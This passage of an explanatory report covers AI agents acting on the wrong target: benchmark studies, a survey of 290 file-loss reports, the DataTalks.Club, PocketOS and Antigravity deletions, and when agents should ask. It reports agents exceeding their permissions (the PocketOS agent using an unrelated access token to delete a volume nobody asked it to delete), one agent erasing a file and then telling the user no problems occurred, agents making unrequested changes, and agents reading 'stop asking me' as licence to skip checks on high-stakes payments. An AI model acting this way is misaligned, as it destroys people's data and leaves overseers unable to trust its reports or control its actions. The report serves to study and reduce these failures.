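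Whether the gate is worth using depends on how bad a wrong action is compared with a question. If each of the 205 pauses means one question for the user, and the answer always leads to the right action, the gate is better whenever a wrong action is more than about 2.6 times as bad as a question (205/78). Deleting the wrong file easily meets that condition, but opening the wrong one may not. This calculation ignores the risk that users who have to answer questions on two thirds of their requests may start to approve them without reading.

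The experiment also required the baselines to act but let the gated methods ask, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the gate and how much from permission to ask. A plain prompt such as "ask if you aren't sure" might have prevented many of the same errors with fewer pauses. Babu and Indukuri accept that different prompts could have made the baselines safer. This report later covers how often models ask when they have the choice.

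### Losing the target partway through

The 60 tasks each required one decision, but an agent usually takes several actions in a row. A follow-up, *Binding Drift in Multi-Step Tool-Augmented Agents* (Babu and Indukuri, 2026), tested eight models on 200 office workflows written for the study, and this time gave the models' version numbers. One workflow begins with a request to find the customer-facing "Weekly Sync" in a calendar with four events of that name. Later instructions say only "reschedule that meeting" and "cancel it", so the agent has to remember which of the four it found.

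Among workflows where the agent's first action was on the right entity, 18% later included an action on a wrong one. Babu and Indukuri call this drift, and it happened even though the prompt told the models not to switch silently to a different entity. In workflows with at least three scored actions, 3% of the first two actions and 28% of the third were on a wrong entity.

That jump may not come entirely from losing track. In one workflow, the agent adds a note to Northwind Global's account, changes the renewal date, and emails the account's owner. The third action needs a person instead of an account, so the agent has to look up something new. A fairer test would ask for the same kind of action three times.

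Locking the agent's first choice, so that "it" always means the same account, prevents drift but also preserves a wrong first choice. To measure the harm, Babu and Indukuri added a line to the agent's history naming the wrong entity, such as Northwind Labs, as the one it had already identified. Across 1,280 runs, agents without a lock then took 907 wrong actions, and agents with one took 2,746. For Claude Opus 4.5, the lock raised the number from 52 to 442.

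The setup largely determines the direction of this result, since a lock set to the wrong account will produce actions on the wrong account. Opus's figure of 52 without the lock is more informative because it shows that the model usually rejected the planted account when it was free to. Models did worse in the multi-turn conversations where they kept relying on their own early guesses, but in the workflows the original request still named the right entity.

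In a second check before each action, the small model Nova Micro read the original request and the list of candidates, without the agent's history, and predicted which entity the user meant. This reduced wrong actions from 907 to 189 but raised unnecessary questions from 743 to 2,056. The share of workflows that the agent completed without any error fell from 29.2% to 25.2%, so the check mostly replaced wrong actions with questions.

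### The right identifier in view and the wrong one submitted

In these tests, the agent had to choose between similar candidates. It could also find the right one and then make a mistake when writing the tool call. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case. GPT-5.6 Sol had to submit a filtered bibliography for a research review. A lookup returned the identifiers "cites_filtered_v3" for the bibliography and "rev_cutoff_61" for the review. The model's tool call identified the review correctly but gave the bibliography as "cset_filtered_61", and the simulated system blocked the action.

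The wrong identifier seems to combine "filtered" from the bibliography with "61" from the review. But the published record omits three of the model's five lookups, so the model might instead have copied a real identifier from one of those.

In another case, the same model changed a setting on a service called "admin-api" and then had to create a follow-up task for that service. It entered the change request's number in a field that should have contained the service's name. The number was real but was the wrong value for that field, as when a model returned funding totals instead of maximum awards. The field was called "reference_id", so a person could easily have made the same mistake.

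Lin and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations and don't give a rate for wrong identifiers, but their main results put a limit on it. They built 656 cases in areas such as customer service, finance and healthcare, and tested five models, each in two harnesses (the software that runs a model as an agent and carries out its tool calls). In 131 of the cases, the agent had to gather specific evidence and then take exactly one action.

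When agents had all the required evidence before they acted, they succeeded 93.2% to 100% of the time in nine of the ten set-ups, and 83.3% of the time in the tenth. Success required the right tool, the right target and exact values in every field. GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness succeeded in 97.2% of such attempts, so at most 2.8% failed because of a wrong identifier.

Overall success was much lower, between 37.7% and 67.2% across all 656 cases. Acting too early was a more common problem. In the single-action cases where the agent tried to act, it did so before it had the required evidence 37.0% to 66.9% of the time. These figures aren't rates of wrong-target actions, because an agent can act too early on the right target, for example by refunding the right charge without confirming that it was a duplicate.

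The scoring catches one form of confusion between sources. If an agent must refund charge C2 but looks up only charge C1, the evaluator doesn't accept the record of C1 as evidence about C2, even if both charges are for $49.99. Lin and colleagues tested this with 20 records about the wrong entity, and the evaluator rejected all 20. They don't report how often agents made this mistake.

Models may be better at spotting a wrong value than at avoiding one. Lin and colleagues tested three set-ups using DeepSeek and GLM models. Given complete evidence and a proposed action, each set-up rejected all 24 actions that contained an invalid value. They approved 95% to 99% of the actions in 100 valid cases, but succeeded in only 28% to 52% of those cases when they had to gather the evidence and construct the actions themselves. Most of that gap probably comes from the extra work of gathering evidence,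 but the rejections help explain why a second check can be useful.

Agents rarely submitted the wrong thing when they had complete evidence about one clear target, but did so far more often when choosing between several plausible events or accounts. Errors in copying identifiers therefore seem to be a small part of the problem.

### Clicking the wrong button

Some agents work through a screen, as a person would, and have to choose a point to click rather than give an address or an account number. *ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tests only this step. Experienced users of 23 programs, including Photoshop, Excel and AutoCAD, took screenshots during their normal work and drew a box around the button or other element that an instruction referred to. The test has 1,581 instructions, each with its own screenshot, and a click is correct if it lands inside the box.

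The boxes cover 0.07% of the screenshot on average. On a screen of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels, that is a square about 76 pixels wide. At least two people reviewed each instruction and resolved any ambiguity, so every instruction has exactly one target.

In early 2025, the best model got 18.9% of the targets right. OpenAI now lists scores of 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra, 87.3% for Claude Fable 5 and 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra therefore misses about 115 of the 1,581 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol about 365. These are the best results across effort settings, as with OpenAI's MRCR scores, and the models had no extra tools, such as one for zooming in.

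With an error rate of 7.3% per click, an agent would make ten clicks in a row without a mistake only 47% of the time, assuming every click were this hard and the errors were independent. Most clicks are easier than that, though, and an agent can look at the screen again and correct a mistake, unless the click did something it can't undo, such as sending a payment.

An agent that misses its target can click another button or empty background, and a single accuracy score counts both as the same error. In *ConClick*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that should click "Review details" on an invoice but clicks "Pay now" instead. They collected 161,640 clicks from ten open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on *ScreenSpot-Pro* and four other sets of screenshots, and used software to detect every element on each screen.

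On average, about 74% to 88% of the wrong clicks hit another element, depending on the set. Random clicks would have done so only about 23% to 39% of the time, because much of a screen is empty. So in most misses, the models were choosing a different element rather than aiming at the right one and clicking slightly off.

In the photo test with rows of cars and cups, most mix-ups involved the object next to the target. Wrong clicks were also densest near the target, but more of them landed outside a rectangle three times the target's width and height than inside it. When the target is a small icon, an element outside that rectangle can still be in the same toolbar.

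Different models often chose the same wrong element. When at least two models got an instruction wrong, two or more of them had clicked the same distractor in 55% to 79% of cases. Some screens evidently mislead more than one model, as the time tasks in the office test may have done. This limits how much a second opinion from a similar model can help, because that model may make the same mistake.

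A model can choose the wrong object because that object's text matches a word in the request. When Li and colleagues asked for the control that deletes a file or folder, a method that zooms in around the model's first guess ended up on the File tab of a code editor in the background. *GUI-Perturbed* (2026) lists this kind of error alongside others, such as choosing a related but incorrect element, or naming the right element in the reasoning and then outputting made-up coordinates. The last of these is much like the bibliography case, where the lookup had returned the right identifier and the model submitted another.

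Zhang and colleagues used the wrong clicks for training. They collected 4,292 pairs, each containing a target and the distractor that a model had clicked instead. They then trained Qwen3-VL-8B to score the target higher than the distractor by a set margin, much like the lead that the action gate requires. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on *ScreenSpot-Pro* rose from 54.7% to 66.0%. The training also included an equal number of ordinary examples, so the pairs may not account for the whole gain.

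Some clicks scored as wrong would have done what the user wanted. *Right Click, Wrong Box* (2026) examined rejected clicks on *ScreenSpot-v2*, an easier test, and found that some had hit a part of the right control that lay outside the marked box, or a second button with the same function. Among groups of rejected clicks that included one from a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters, 20.6% would have had the right effect. The share was 2.9% among groups that came only from 3-billion-parameter models.

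If this trend continues in larger models, a fair number of Astra's 115 misses could be harmless, and others may have landed on empty background, so 7.3% is an upper limit on how often Astra chose the wrong element in this test. Nobody has published a breakdown of where its wrong clicks landed, so we can't tell how many would have hit something like "Pay now".

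## What damage has this done in real use?

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines real losses rather than mistakes in simulated offices. It collects 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to people's files. "YOLO", short for "you only live once", is developers' slang for letting an agent run without asking for approval.

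Of these 290 reports, 205 came from public bug trackers on GitHub, a site where developers share code. The rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US database of security flaws. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all of them, and reviewed the results.

Someone suffered confirmed harm in 158 of the reports, while 49 demonstrate a way to attack an agent and 83 describe a weakness without any demonstrated harm. In the first two groups, agents overwrote or corrupted files in 44% of cases, deleted them in 39% and leaked secrets such as passwords in 17%. Where the report recorded the agent's reaction, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had happened. One erased the contents of a file and then told the user that no problems had occurred.

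### What the agents got wrong

Zhong and colleagues list the model as a cause in 168 of the 290 reports, the harness in 218 and the user's handling of approvals in 105. Many reports have more than one cause. In 130 of them the model took a wrong action, which could be of three kinds:

- **Wrong goal (76 reports).** The model did something other than what the user wanted, such as deleting files that it should have archived.
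- **Wrong scope (50 reports).** The model understood the task but went too far. One user asked an agent to delete the files it had created, and it deleted all the project's code.
- **Incorrect tool use (27 reports).** The model had the right idea but wrote a faulty command.

These add up to 153, so some reports count more than once.

None of these groups matches wrong-target actions exactly. For example, an agent that deletes files instead of archiving them has chosen the right files but the wrong action, and one that deletes a whole project has deleted many other files along with the right ones. The paper gives no separate total for wrong-target actions, but its list of reports includes some. In one report, Claude Code wrote faulty versions of some Cyrillic web addresses into the settings of a live system. One of these was valid, like the wrong Sergei's email address, and belonged to an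 unrelated third party.

Some commands don't name the folder they act on. For example, `rm -rf *` deletes everything in the current folder. In one report, a user interrupted Claude Code, which then lost track of its current folder and ran this command in the project's main folder instead of a subfolder for finished builds, where the command would have been right.

In 28 reports, the harness had removed the user's instructions from the context when it shortened a long session. These cases differ from interference because even a better model can't follow instructions that are no longer in its context.

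### The folder named "~"

In November 2025, a GitHub user reported that Claude Code had deleted their home folder, which holds a person's documents, downloads and settings. Docker, a company that sells software for isolating agents, explains how it happened:

1. Claude Code created a folder named "~" by mistake.
2. It later tried to remove the folder with the command `rm -rf ~`.
3. The shell, the program that interprets typed commands, treats an unquoted "~" as an abbreviation for the user's home folder. It therefore replaced the symbol with the home folder's full address.
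4. The deletion program received only that address and deleted the home folder.

Putting the symbol in quotation marks would have prevented this. Zhong and colleagues describe the same error with a file named "~" and class it as incorrect tool use. The agent had apparently picked the right object but written a name that the shell interpreted as something else. The simulated system blocked the action when GPT-5.6 Sol submitted the wrong identifier for a bibliography, but here the wrong name referred to a real folder that the agent had permission to delete.

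### A file system that can undo mistakes

Most harnesses try to prevent such losses by asking the user to approve commands. This often fails because the prompt shows the command but not its effect. Someone who sees `rm -rf ~` has to know how the shell will interpret it. In 80 of the reports, the user had switched to automatic approval. One user who did get prompts approved the deletion of configuration files each time without reading the prompts.

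Zhong and colleagues instead built YoloFS, a layer that sits between the agent and the computer's files. It works like this:

1. When the agent runs a command, YoloFS stores the changes separately and leaves the original files alone. The agent sees the files as if the changes were real.
2. After each command, YoloFS lists the files that the command created, changed or deleted.
3. If the list looks wrong, the agent can return to the state before the command.
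4. Nobody can undo the reading of a password, so YoloFS can stop a command when it tries to open a sensitive file and ask the user about that file.
5. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and accepts or rejects them. The agent can't accept its own changes.

The researchers tested Claude Code with and without YoloFS on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage. For example, a program meant to tidy code layout also deleted the documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten of the 11 tasks. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. It accepted the changes in the other three, but they were still waiting for the user's review.

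YoloFS also reduced interruptions. On 112 routine tasks, such as copying or deleting a single file, the user had to respond to Claude Code an average of 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it. Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. OpenAI's Codex, without YoloFS, also needed an average of 0.4 responses per task and completed every task.

The eight reversals are encouraging, but wrong-target actions may be harder to catch. The test projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, and the damage usually didn't fit the request. If an agent confuses two folders of lease documents and deletes the wrong one, the list will show one deleted lease folder, as the agent expected. The three changes that Claude accepted were of this kind. In one, a script for publishing a website copied the source code to a new place and deleted the original. Claude treated this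 as a normal part of publishing. The user could still have rejected the change, but the researchers didn't test whether real users would notice it.

YoloFS would probably have stopped the "~" command, because by default it asks before a command touches the home folder. But it runs only on Linux and protects only files. In two of the best-documented incidents, the agent deleted data held by a cloud company.

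### DataTalks.Club: the list changed during the clean-up

On 26 February 2026, Claude Code deleted the database and servers behind the online courses of DataTalks.Club. The engineer in charge, Alexey Grigorev, published a detailed account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, under the name alexeyondata.

Grigorev was moving a different website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, using Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources such as servers and databases. Terraform records the resources it manages in a list called a state file. Claude advised keeping this website separate from the course platform, but Grigorev combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

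The deletion then happened in several steps:

1. Grigorev had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the cloud account as empty and started creating resources that already existed.
2. Grigorev stopped this and asked Claude to delete only the new duplicates.
3. While Claude was working, Grigorev copied over the old Terraform folder so that Claude could compare the duplicates with the originals. Claude unpacked it, and the old state file, which listed the course platform, replaced the new one.
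4. Claude then gave up on deleting the duplicates individually and ran `terraform destroy`, which removes everything in the state file.

Before running the command, Claude wrote that removing the resources through Terraform would be cleaner because Terraform had created them. Terraform had created the duplicates, but it had also created the course platform. Claude meant to remove the duplicates, but the list that determined what the command would remove had changed since Grigorev made the request.

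Fortune (2026) attributes the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. The missing state file explains the duplicates, but if the old state file had stayed on the old computer, `terraform destroy` would probably have removed only those duplicates. The deletion also required Claude to replace one list with another and then use the new one without checking its contents.

The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and scores, including 1,943,200 rows in one table alone. The deletion also removed its automatic backups. AWS staff found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see from his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. Grigorev accepts the blame for letting the agent run these commands, and now reviews and runs them himself.

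### PocketOS: a test volume that wasn't one

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage their bookings. In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's live database in a single request that took nine seconds, according to founder Jer Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

The agent was Claude Opus 4.6, running in the code editor Cursor. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. When some login details didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It found an access token, which works like a password, in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, without realising that it also let its holder delete live data.

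When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is weaker evidence than Claude's reasoning in the DataTalks.Club case, which Claude wrote before it acted, because the agent could have built a plausible explanation from the record of what had happened. Still, confusing the test volume with the live one fits the task the agent was doing.

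Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, shows the agent's request, which identifies the volume only by a code beginning "3d2c42fb". The code doesn't show whether the volume holds test or live data, so a person asked to approve the request would have had to look it up. By comparison, anyone looking at the photo of a row of cars can see that the model has described the wrong one.

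The volume also held its own backups, so at first PocketOS could only restore a three-month-old copy. On the Saturday after the deletion, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payments, calendars and emails.

Railway later recovered the data, Tom's Hardware reports. Railway also kept backups at another site, but the deletion had made them look unavailable, according to a company statement quoted in ABC News' *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Railway now lets users reverse such a deletion for 48 hours.

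### Google Antigravity: a path cut short

In late 2025, Google's coding agent Antigravity deleted everything on a user's D: drive. According to a report collected by the AI Incident Database, the user, a photographer and graphic designer identified as Tassos M, was building a program to sort photos into folders. Windows Central reports that he had asked the agent to clear the program's cache, a store of temporary files, so that a server could restart.

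The agent then ran `rmdir /s /q d:\`, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433*. This command deletes the whole drive without asking for confirmation. The user tried to recover the files but largely failed.

The agent reviewed its logs afterwards and concluded that it had meant to delete a folder inside the project. Zhong and colleagues attribute the error to how the software handled quotation marks. Software that misreads the quotation marks around an address such as `D:\photos\cache` can cut it off after `D:\`, leaving a valid address for the entire drive. Their collection also includes a case where Cursor deleted more than 350 gigabytes from a D: drive because of broken quotation marks.

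Tassos M had been using Turbo mode, which lets Antigravity run commands without approval. Slashdot reports that he accepted part of the responsibility but argued that a tool able to issue such a destructive command shares it.

### Comparing the causes

The three incidents look similar from the outside, since in each one an agent deleted far more than anyone wanted. Their causes differ:

| Incident | Mistaken referent | Excessive scope | Malformed command | Excessive permissions |
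|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataTalks.Club | yes | no | no | yes |
| PocketOS | probably | yes | no | yes |
| Antigravity | no | no | yes | yes |

"Excessive scope" here means the agent set out to do more than the user had asked. At DataTalks.Club, the agent was trying to carry out a deletion the user had asked for. At PocketOS, deleting even the right volume would have gone beyond the task.

Better tracking of sources might have helped at DataTalks.Club and perhaps at PocketOS, but probably not with Antigravity, where the agent had the right folder but ran a command with the wrong address. Tighter permissions would have limited the damage in all three. This pattern is partly a result of how incidents become public, since there is no disaster to report when an agent tries to delete the wrong database but lacks permission.

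### Why the reports give no error rate

We can't calculate an error rate from these reports because nobody knows how many actions agents took in total. The 130 reports of wrong actions between February 2024 and March 2026 would amount to one in about 77,000 sessions if agents ran ten million sessions in that period, or one in about 7.7 million if they ran a billion. The real rate could be much higher than either figure, because nobody knows how many wrong actions went unreported.

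For the same reason, the reports can't be used to rank products. Claude Code appears in 97 of them and Codex in 61, but those counts depend on how many people use each product and how readily they file public bug reports.

People are also more likely to report a dramatic loss than a small one, such as a file they restored in ten seconds. Among reports with a known outcome, 40% describe harm that users couldn't fully reverse, which is probably too high for agent mistakes in general. In 83% of the cases with known details, the user noticed the harm immediately. That share is probably too high as well, because people can't report harm they haven't noticed.

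The reports also don't show whether people would have made fewer mistakes. Less than two weeks before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer had two conflicting volumes and deleted one using the same kind of request. "Unfortunately, I deleted the wrong one," the customer wrote in the support thread *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026). The deleted volume contained the live data. In a duplicate thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that deletions made this way were immediate and permanent. The customer doesn't mention an agent, so a person apparently made this wrong-target error.

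Even a complete log may not reveal the cause. In December 2025, Claude Code deleted most of the files on a user's Mac with the command `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`, which Willison (2025) reproduces. The first three items are ordinary project folders, and the last is the home folder. The command shows what the agent deleted, but not why it included the home folder.

The 290 reports also cover only files, so they can't show how often agents email the wrong person or change the wrong customer's account. Such errors may be less likely to become public. Someone whose drive disappears will notice and can post the log, but a note in the wrong patient's record looks like any other note. If a hospital finds one, it has to protect both patients' privacy, which makes it harder to publish what happened.

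## Do models notice that a request is unclear, and do they ask?

The PocketOS agent apparently guessed which volume it was deleting. It could have looked up the volume's code first, or asked someone. A model can likewise guess, check or ask whenever a request fits more than one object.

Suppose a user with two leases in a folder writes "Summarise the lease" or "Delete the lease". The earlier messages make it 90% likely that the user means lease A. The model can:

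1. act on lease A without mentioning the other one
2. act on lease A and say that it did
3. look for more evidence, for example in the user's emails
4. ask which lease the user means

### Why a 90% guess can suit a summary but not a deletion

The expected time lost to a guess is the chance that it is wrong multiplied by the time the mistake would waste. The numbers here are invented and measure minutes of the user's time. A question takes half a minute. A wrong summary wastes 20 minutes on average if it doesn't name the lease, because the user may rely on it, and 2 minutes if it does, because the user can see the mistake and ask again. A wrong deletion is permanent and wastes 600 minutes. Looking for more evidence takes 0.1 minutes and makes the guess 99% reliable.

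| Option | Summary | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Act without naming the lease | 0.1 × 20 = 2 | 0.1 × 600 = 60 |
| Act and name the lease | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 | 0.1 × 600 = 60 |
| Look further, then act and name it | 0.1 + 0.01 × 2 = 0.12 | 0.1 + 0.01 × 600 = 6.1 |
| Ask | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For the summary, guessing and naming the lease is better than asking. For the deletion, asking is by far the best option, even after a search that leaves only a 1% chance of error. Naming the lease doesn't help with a deletion, because the user reads the message after the file is gone.

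If p is the chance that the guess is right, L the cost of a mistake and q the cost of a question, the model should ask when (1 − p) × L > q, or

p < 1 − q/L

With these numbers, a model that names the lease should ask before summarizing only if it is less than 75% sure, and before deleting unless it is more than 99.9% sure. If the user can restore a deleted file from the bin in a minute, the threshold for deletion drops to 50%, and the model can again act on its 90% guess without asking.

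The rule depends on the model estimating p accurately. A model that is right 90% of the time but treats every guess as certain will never ask. In the memory tests, models seldom expressed doubt when they were wrong, which is some reason for concern.

### What developers ask for

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how its models should behave. In the version published last October, OpenAI (2025) told models to give a safe guess when a user's intent was unclear, "stating assumptions and asking clarifying questions as appropriate". It also told them to avoid trivial questions and assume that users want roughly what a reasonable person would want. Agents had to be more careful and minimise irreversible harm. In one example, a user asks the model to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. The model should offer to show the list of newsletters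 first, and to archive the emails instead of deleting them.

That is close to the cost calculation, and the current version of the Spec keeps much of it. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values. According to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI wants models to use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), from the German trade site KIberblick, describes the new guidance on context: when something is unclear, sensitive or expensive, the model should state its assumption or ask, instead of deciding silently. For example, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user before paying if the bank details have changed.

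*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new versions of the spec. Under the new version, a model should answer an ambiguous question by covering all the readings where possible. Lee and colleagues counted this as a complete answer to a question about people who share a name. The model should also treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a test. But the principle of controlling side effects now ranks lower, so a user can explicitly override it.

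Anthropic has a similar document, its constitution for Claude. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI's document consists of principles and rules of action, while Anthropic's emphasises character and virtue. Anthropic's approach presumably leaves Claude more room to judge whether to act or ask.

The Spec describes what OpenAI is aiming for. As KIberblick points out, OpenAI acknowledges there that its released models "do not yet fully reflect" the guidance.

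### How often models guess instead

Babu and Indukuri's office test forced its baseline agents to act. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) let agents either act or ask, and told every model to ask a short question "instead of guessing" if a request was ambiguous.

The paper introduces SABench, a set of 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task comes with a list of the changes that the user has authorised, and a program compares this list with what the agent did:

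unrequested changes = changes made − (changes authorised + bookkeeping)

The minus sign here means removing items from a list. Bookkeeping covers only marking an email as read after dealing with it. In one task, the user asked the agent to respond to a client's complaint. Four of the 11 models sent the reply but also commented on a linked support ticket. A test of the final result would pass them, but SABench records the comment as an unrequested change.

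In 45 of the tasks, the request is ambiguous. The user might ask the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email when Alice has sent two with that subject. The agent isn't authorised to change anything until it asks, so any change before then counts as a violation, even if the agent guesses correctly.

The 11 models, which include GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are all older than today's best. They made unrequested changes in 15.2% of all runs. On ambiguous requests, they acted without asking in 192 of 495 runs, or 38.8%. The rate depended heavily on how the candidates were arranged:

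| Setting of the ambiguous request | Tasks | Acted without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Largely separate items | 12 | 10.6% |
| People outside the office could be affected | 12 | 16.7% |
| Related items in different tools | 13 | 62.2% |
| Items linked in a thread or series | 8 | 76.1% |

The models can ask, since they usually did when the candidates were separate items. They mostly didn't ask when the candidates belonged to one email thread, or when a customer's email and an internal ticket were about the same problem.

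The 76.1% is a weak estimate, however. SABench makes four or five tasks from each template, so those eight tasks must come from just two templates. One of them has both of Alice's emails in the same thread, where many people would assume that the newer one is meant. Three human judges reviewed some of the tasks, and a majority agreed that a question was necessary in 10 of the 13 ambiguous cases where they reached a clear verdict. If one of the two templates is debatable, a large part of the 76.1% is debatable too.

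The paper's headline figure is that 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal contained an unrequested change. But this counts every run on an ambiguous task as a success, because those tasks have no goal to check. In the other 156 tasks, the figure was 4.1%. Most of these unrequested changes in this test therefore came from guessing at unclear requests, and the rest came from doing too much on clear ones.

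None of this shows whether the models noticed the ambiguity. A model that forwards one of Alice's emails may have missed the other, or may have considered both and picked one despite its instructions. An experimenter could take away the tools and ask the model how many emails fit the request. If it lists both but still forwards one when it has the tools, it can recognize the ambiguity but fails to act on it. Similarly, Qwen2.5-VL could identify the relevant image and still answer wrongly.

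### Do stronger models ask more?

The paper observes that stronger models "do not necessarily clarify more", but it doesn't test this separately, and its results are mixed. Within each of three families, the larger model guessed less often. Gemini 3.1 Pro acted without asking on 9 of the 45 ambiguous tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash on 18. GPT-5.4 did so on 12 and GPT-5.4-mini on 15, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so on 14 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 17. Each model had one attempt per task, so a difference of three could easily be chance.

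The pattern does not hold across model families. GLM-5 guessed on 13 tasks, one fewer than Opus. Gemini 3 Flash completed the most tasks but was also among the five models that guessed most. Task completion is an imperfect measure of strength here, though, because a model that asks about a clear request loses credit for not finishing it.

### What needless questions cost

A model could get a perfect score on the ambiguous tasks by always asking. To catch this, *Task Success Is Not Enough* counted how often the agent changed nothing, failed the task and ended with a question when the task was clear. The rate ranged from 2.6% for Gemini 3 Flash to 17.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

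Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash are at opposite ends in how often they ask rather than guess. Pro made 9 fewer guesses than Flash on the ambiguous tasks but asked about 23 more needless questions on the clear ones, or about 2.6 for each guess it avoided. A guess between two emails is wrong about half the time, so Pro asked roughly five needless questions for each wrong action it avoided.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how often users make ambiguous requests. In SABench, 22% of the tasks are ambiguous. If only 5% of a user's requests were ambiguous, the model that asks more often would ask about 14 more needless questions than the other for each guess it avoided. That could still be worth it for deletions, but it would be very annoying for drafts.

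Some of those questions may have been reasonable. The human judges reached a verdict on 48 of the supposedly clear tasks, and in 8 of those a majority thought the agent should ask.

The paper also tested an instruction for agents to stop and ask before sending anything outside the office or changing an item that the user hadn't named. On 115 tasks, this cut the number of runs in which GPT-5.4 made unrequested changes from 21 to 6, but it also cut completed tasks from 110 to 91. All 19 losses came from the 70 clear tasks, because the scoring counts the ambiguous ones as achieved. Two other models showed similar trade-offs. The test has no simulated user to answer questions, so the losses partly count runs that stopped at a question. With a real user, the agent could often have finished the task once it had an answer.

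Interruptions can also make later questions less useful. OpenAI warned in the 2025 Spec that asking for confirmation of trivial actions could train users to approve everything automatically. It gave no data, but at least one user in the file-loss reports approved prompts without reading them.

In the lease example, suppose the model asks "Delete lease A?", there is a 10% chance that the user means lease B, and half the time the user approves without reading. The expected loss is 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 600, or 30.5 minutes, which is less than the 60 minutes for guessing but far more than the 0.5 minutes for a question that the user reads. Asking "Do you mean lease A or lease B?" should work better, because the user can't answer it by clicking "yes".

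### When "stop asking me" becomes a rule

A user who is tired of questions may tell the agent to stop asking. Many agents now save notes about a user's preferences and load them in later sessions. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when an agent saves the instruction to stop asking.

In one experiment, models worked on 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. The first time a model asked for confirmation, the user objected with a phrase like "you don't need to keep asking me". The model then finished the chore and wrote a note. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote in one note that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions".

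The researchers then loaded each model's notes into new sessions with simulated coding and everyday tasks that had much higher stakes. On a ten-point scale, a model rated the stakes of the chores at a median of 2 and those of the new tasks at a median of 9. Each new task contained a problem that the agent could discover by checking with the user or running a test. In one, a $1.2 million payment run was going to an unverified account.

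Without notes, Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 took the unsafe action less than 1% of the time. With notes, Sonnet took it 66 to 81% of the time and Opus 35 to 58%, depending on the kind of task. The notes also made agents skip checks they could have run without asking anyone. Even a request to prioritise speed, with no mention of confirmation, led Sonnet to act unsafely in more than half of the tasks where it should have asked.

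The user gave permission to delete a to-do file, and the agent applied that permission to a payment. This resembles the other errors in which a model connects real information to the wrong thing. Liang and colleagues say it can happen when the agent writes a note that is broader than what the user said, or when it applies a memory too broadly as it acts.

Both seem to happen. A model that judged 599 of the notes rated 93% of them broader than the user's instruction. But when the researchers loaded the full transcript of the chore instead of a note, so nothing about the original situation was missing, Sonnet and Opus still acted unsafely in 10 to 60% of cases. More careful notes would therefore help but probably wouldn't solve the problem. Reading the notes wouldn't reliably reveal the dangerous ones either, because a note's apparent breadth did not consistently predict how much harm it did.

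Every one of these tasks contained a hidden problem, and the software always loaded the note, whether or not it was relevant. The percentages therefore measure how often an agent with such a note misses a problem, not how often the notes would cause damage in ordinary use, where most payments are fine. The phrase "you don't need to keep asking me" is also vague enough that a person might apply it to the next few chores, though they would be unlikely to apply it to a request involving $1.2 million.

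KIberblick reports that under OpenAI's new Model Spec, a model shouldn't save a request made in one situation as a lasting preference unless the user says so. The figures above are for Anthropic's models, so they don't measure how well OpenAI's models follow that rule.

### Can a model say where its answer came from?

If the model guesses without asking, the user can ask afterwards which source it used. The model's reply is useful only if it depends on how the model produced the answer, but the model might instead look through the documents again and name one that seems to fit.

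Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, tested this on four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They gave each model a one-sentence document and a question such as "What is the capital of France?", then asked whether its answer came from the document or from its own knowledge. When the document gave Tokyo as the capital, the model answered "Tokyo" and attributed the answer to the document. When the document was a sentence about snow, the model answered "Paris" and attributed the answer to its own knowledge.

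The experiment depends on the cache, where a model stores the results of its calculations for each token and reuses them when processing later tokens. Those results depend on everything that came before, so the cached results for the same question and answer can differ if they follow different documents.

In the first test, the researchers changed the document in the cache after the model answered but before they asked about the source. For example, they removed the sentence about Tokyo or replaced it with one about Canada. The model could quote the new sentence, but its report of the source never changed, so it wasn't just checking its answer against the changed document.

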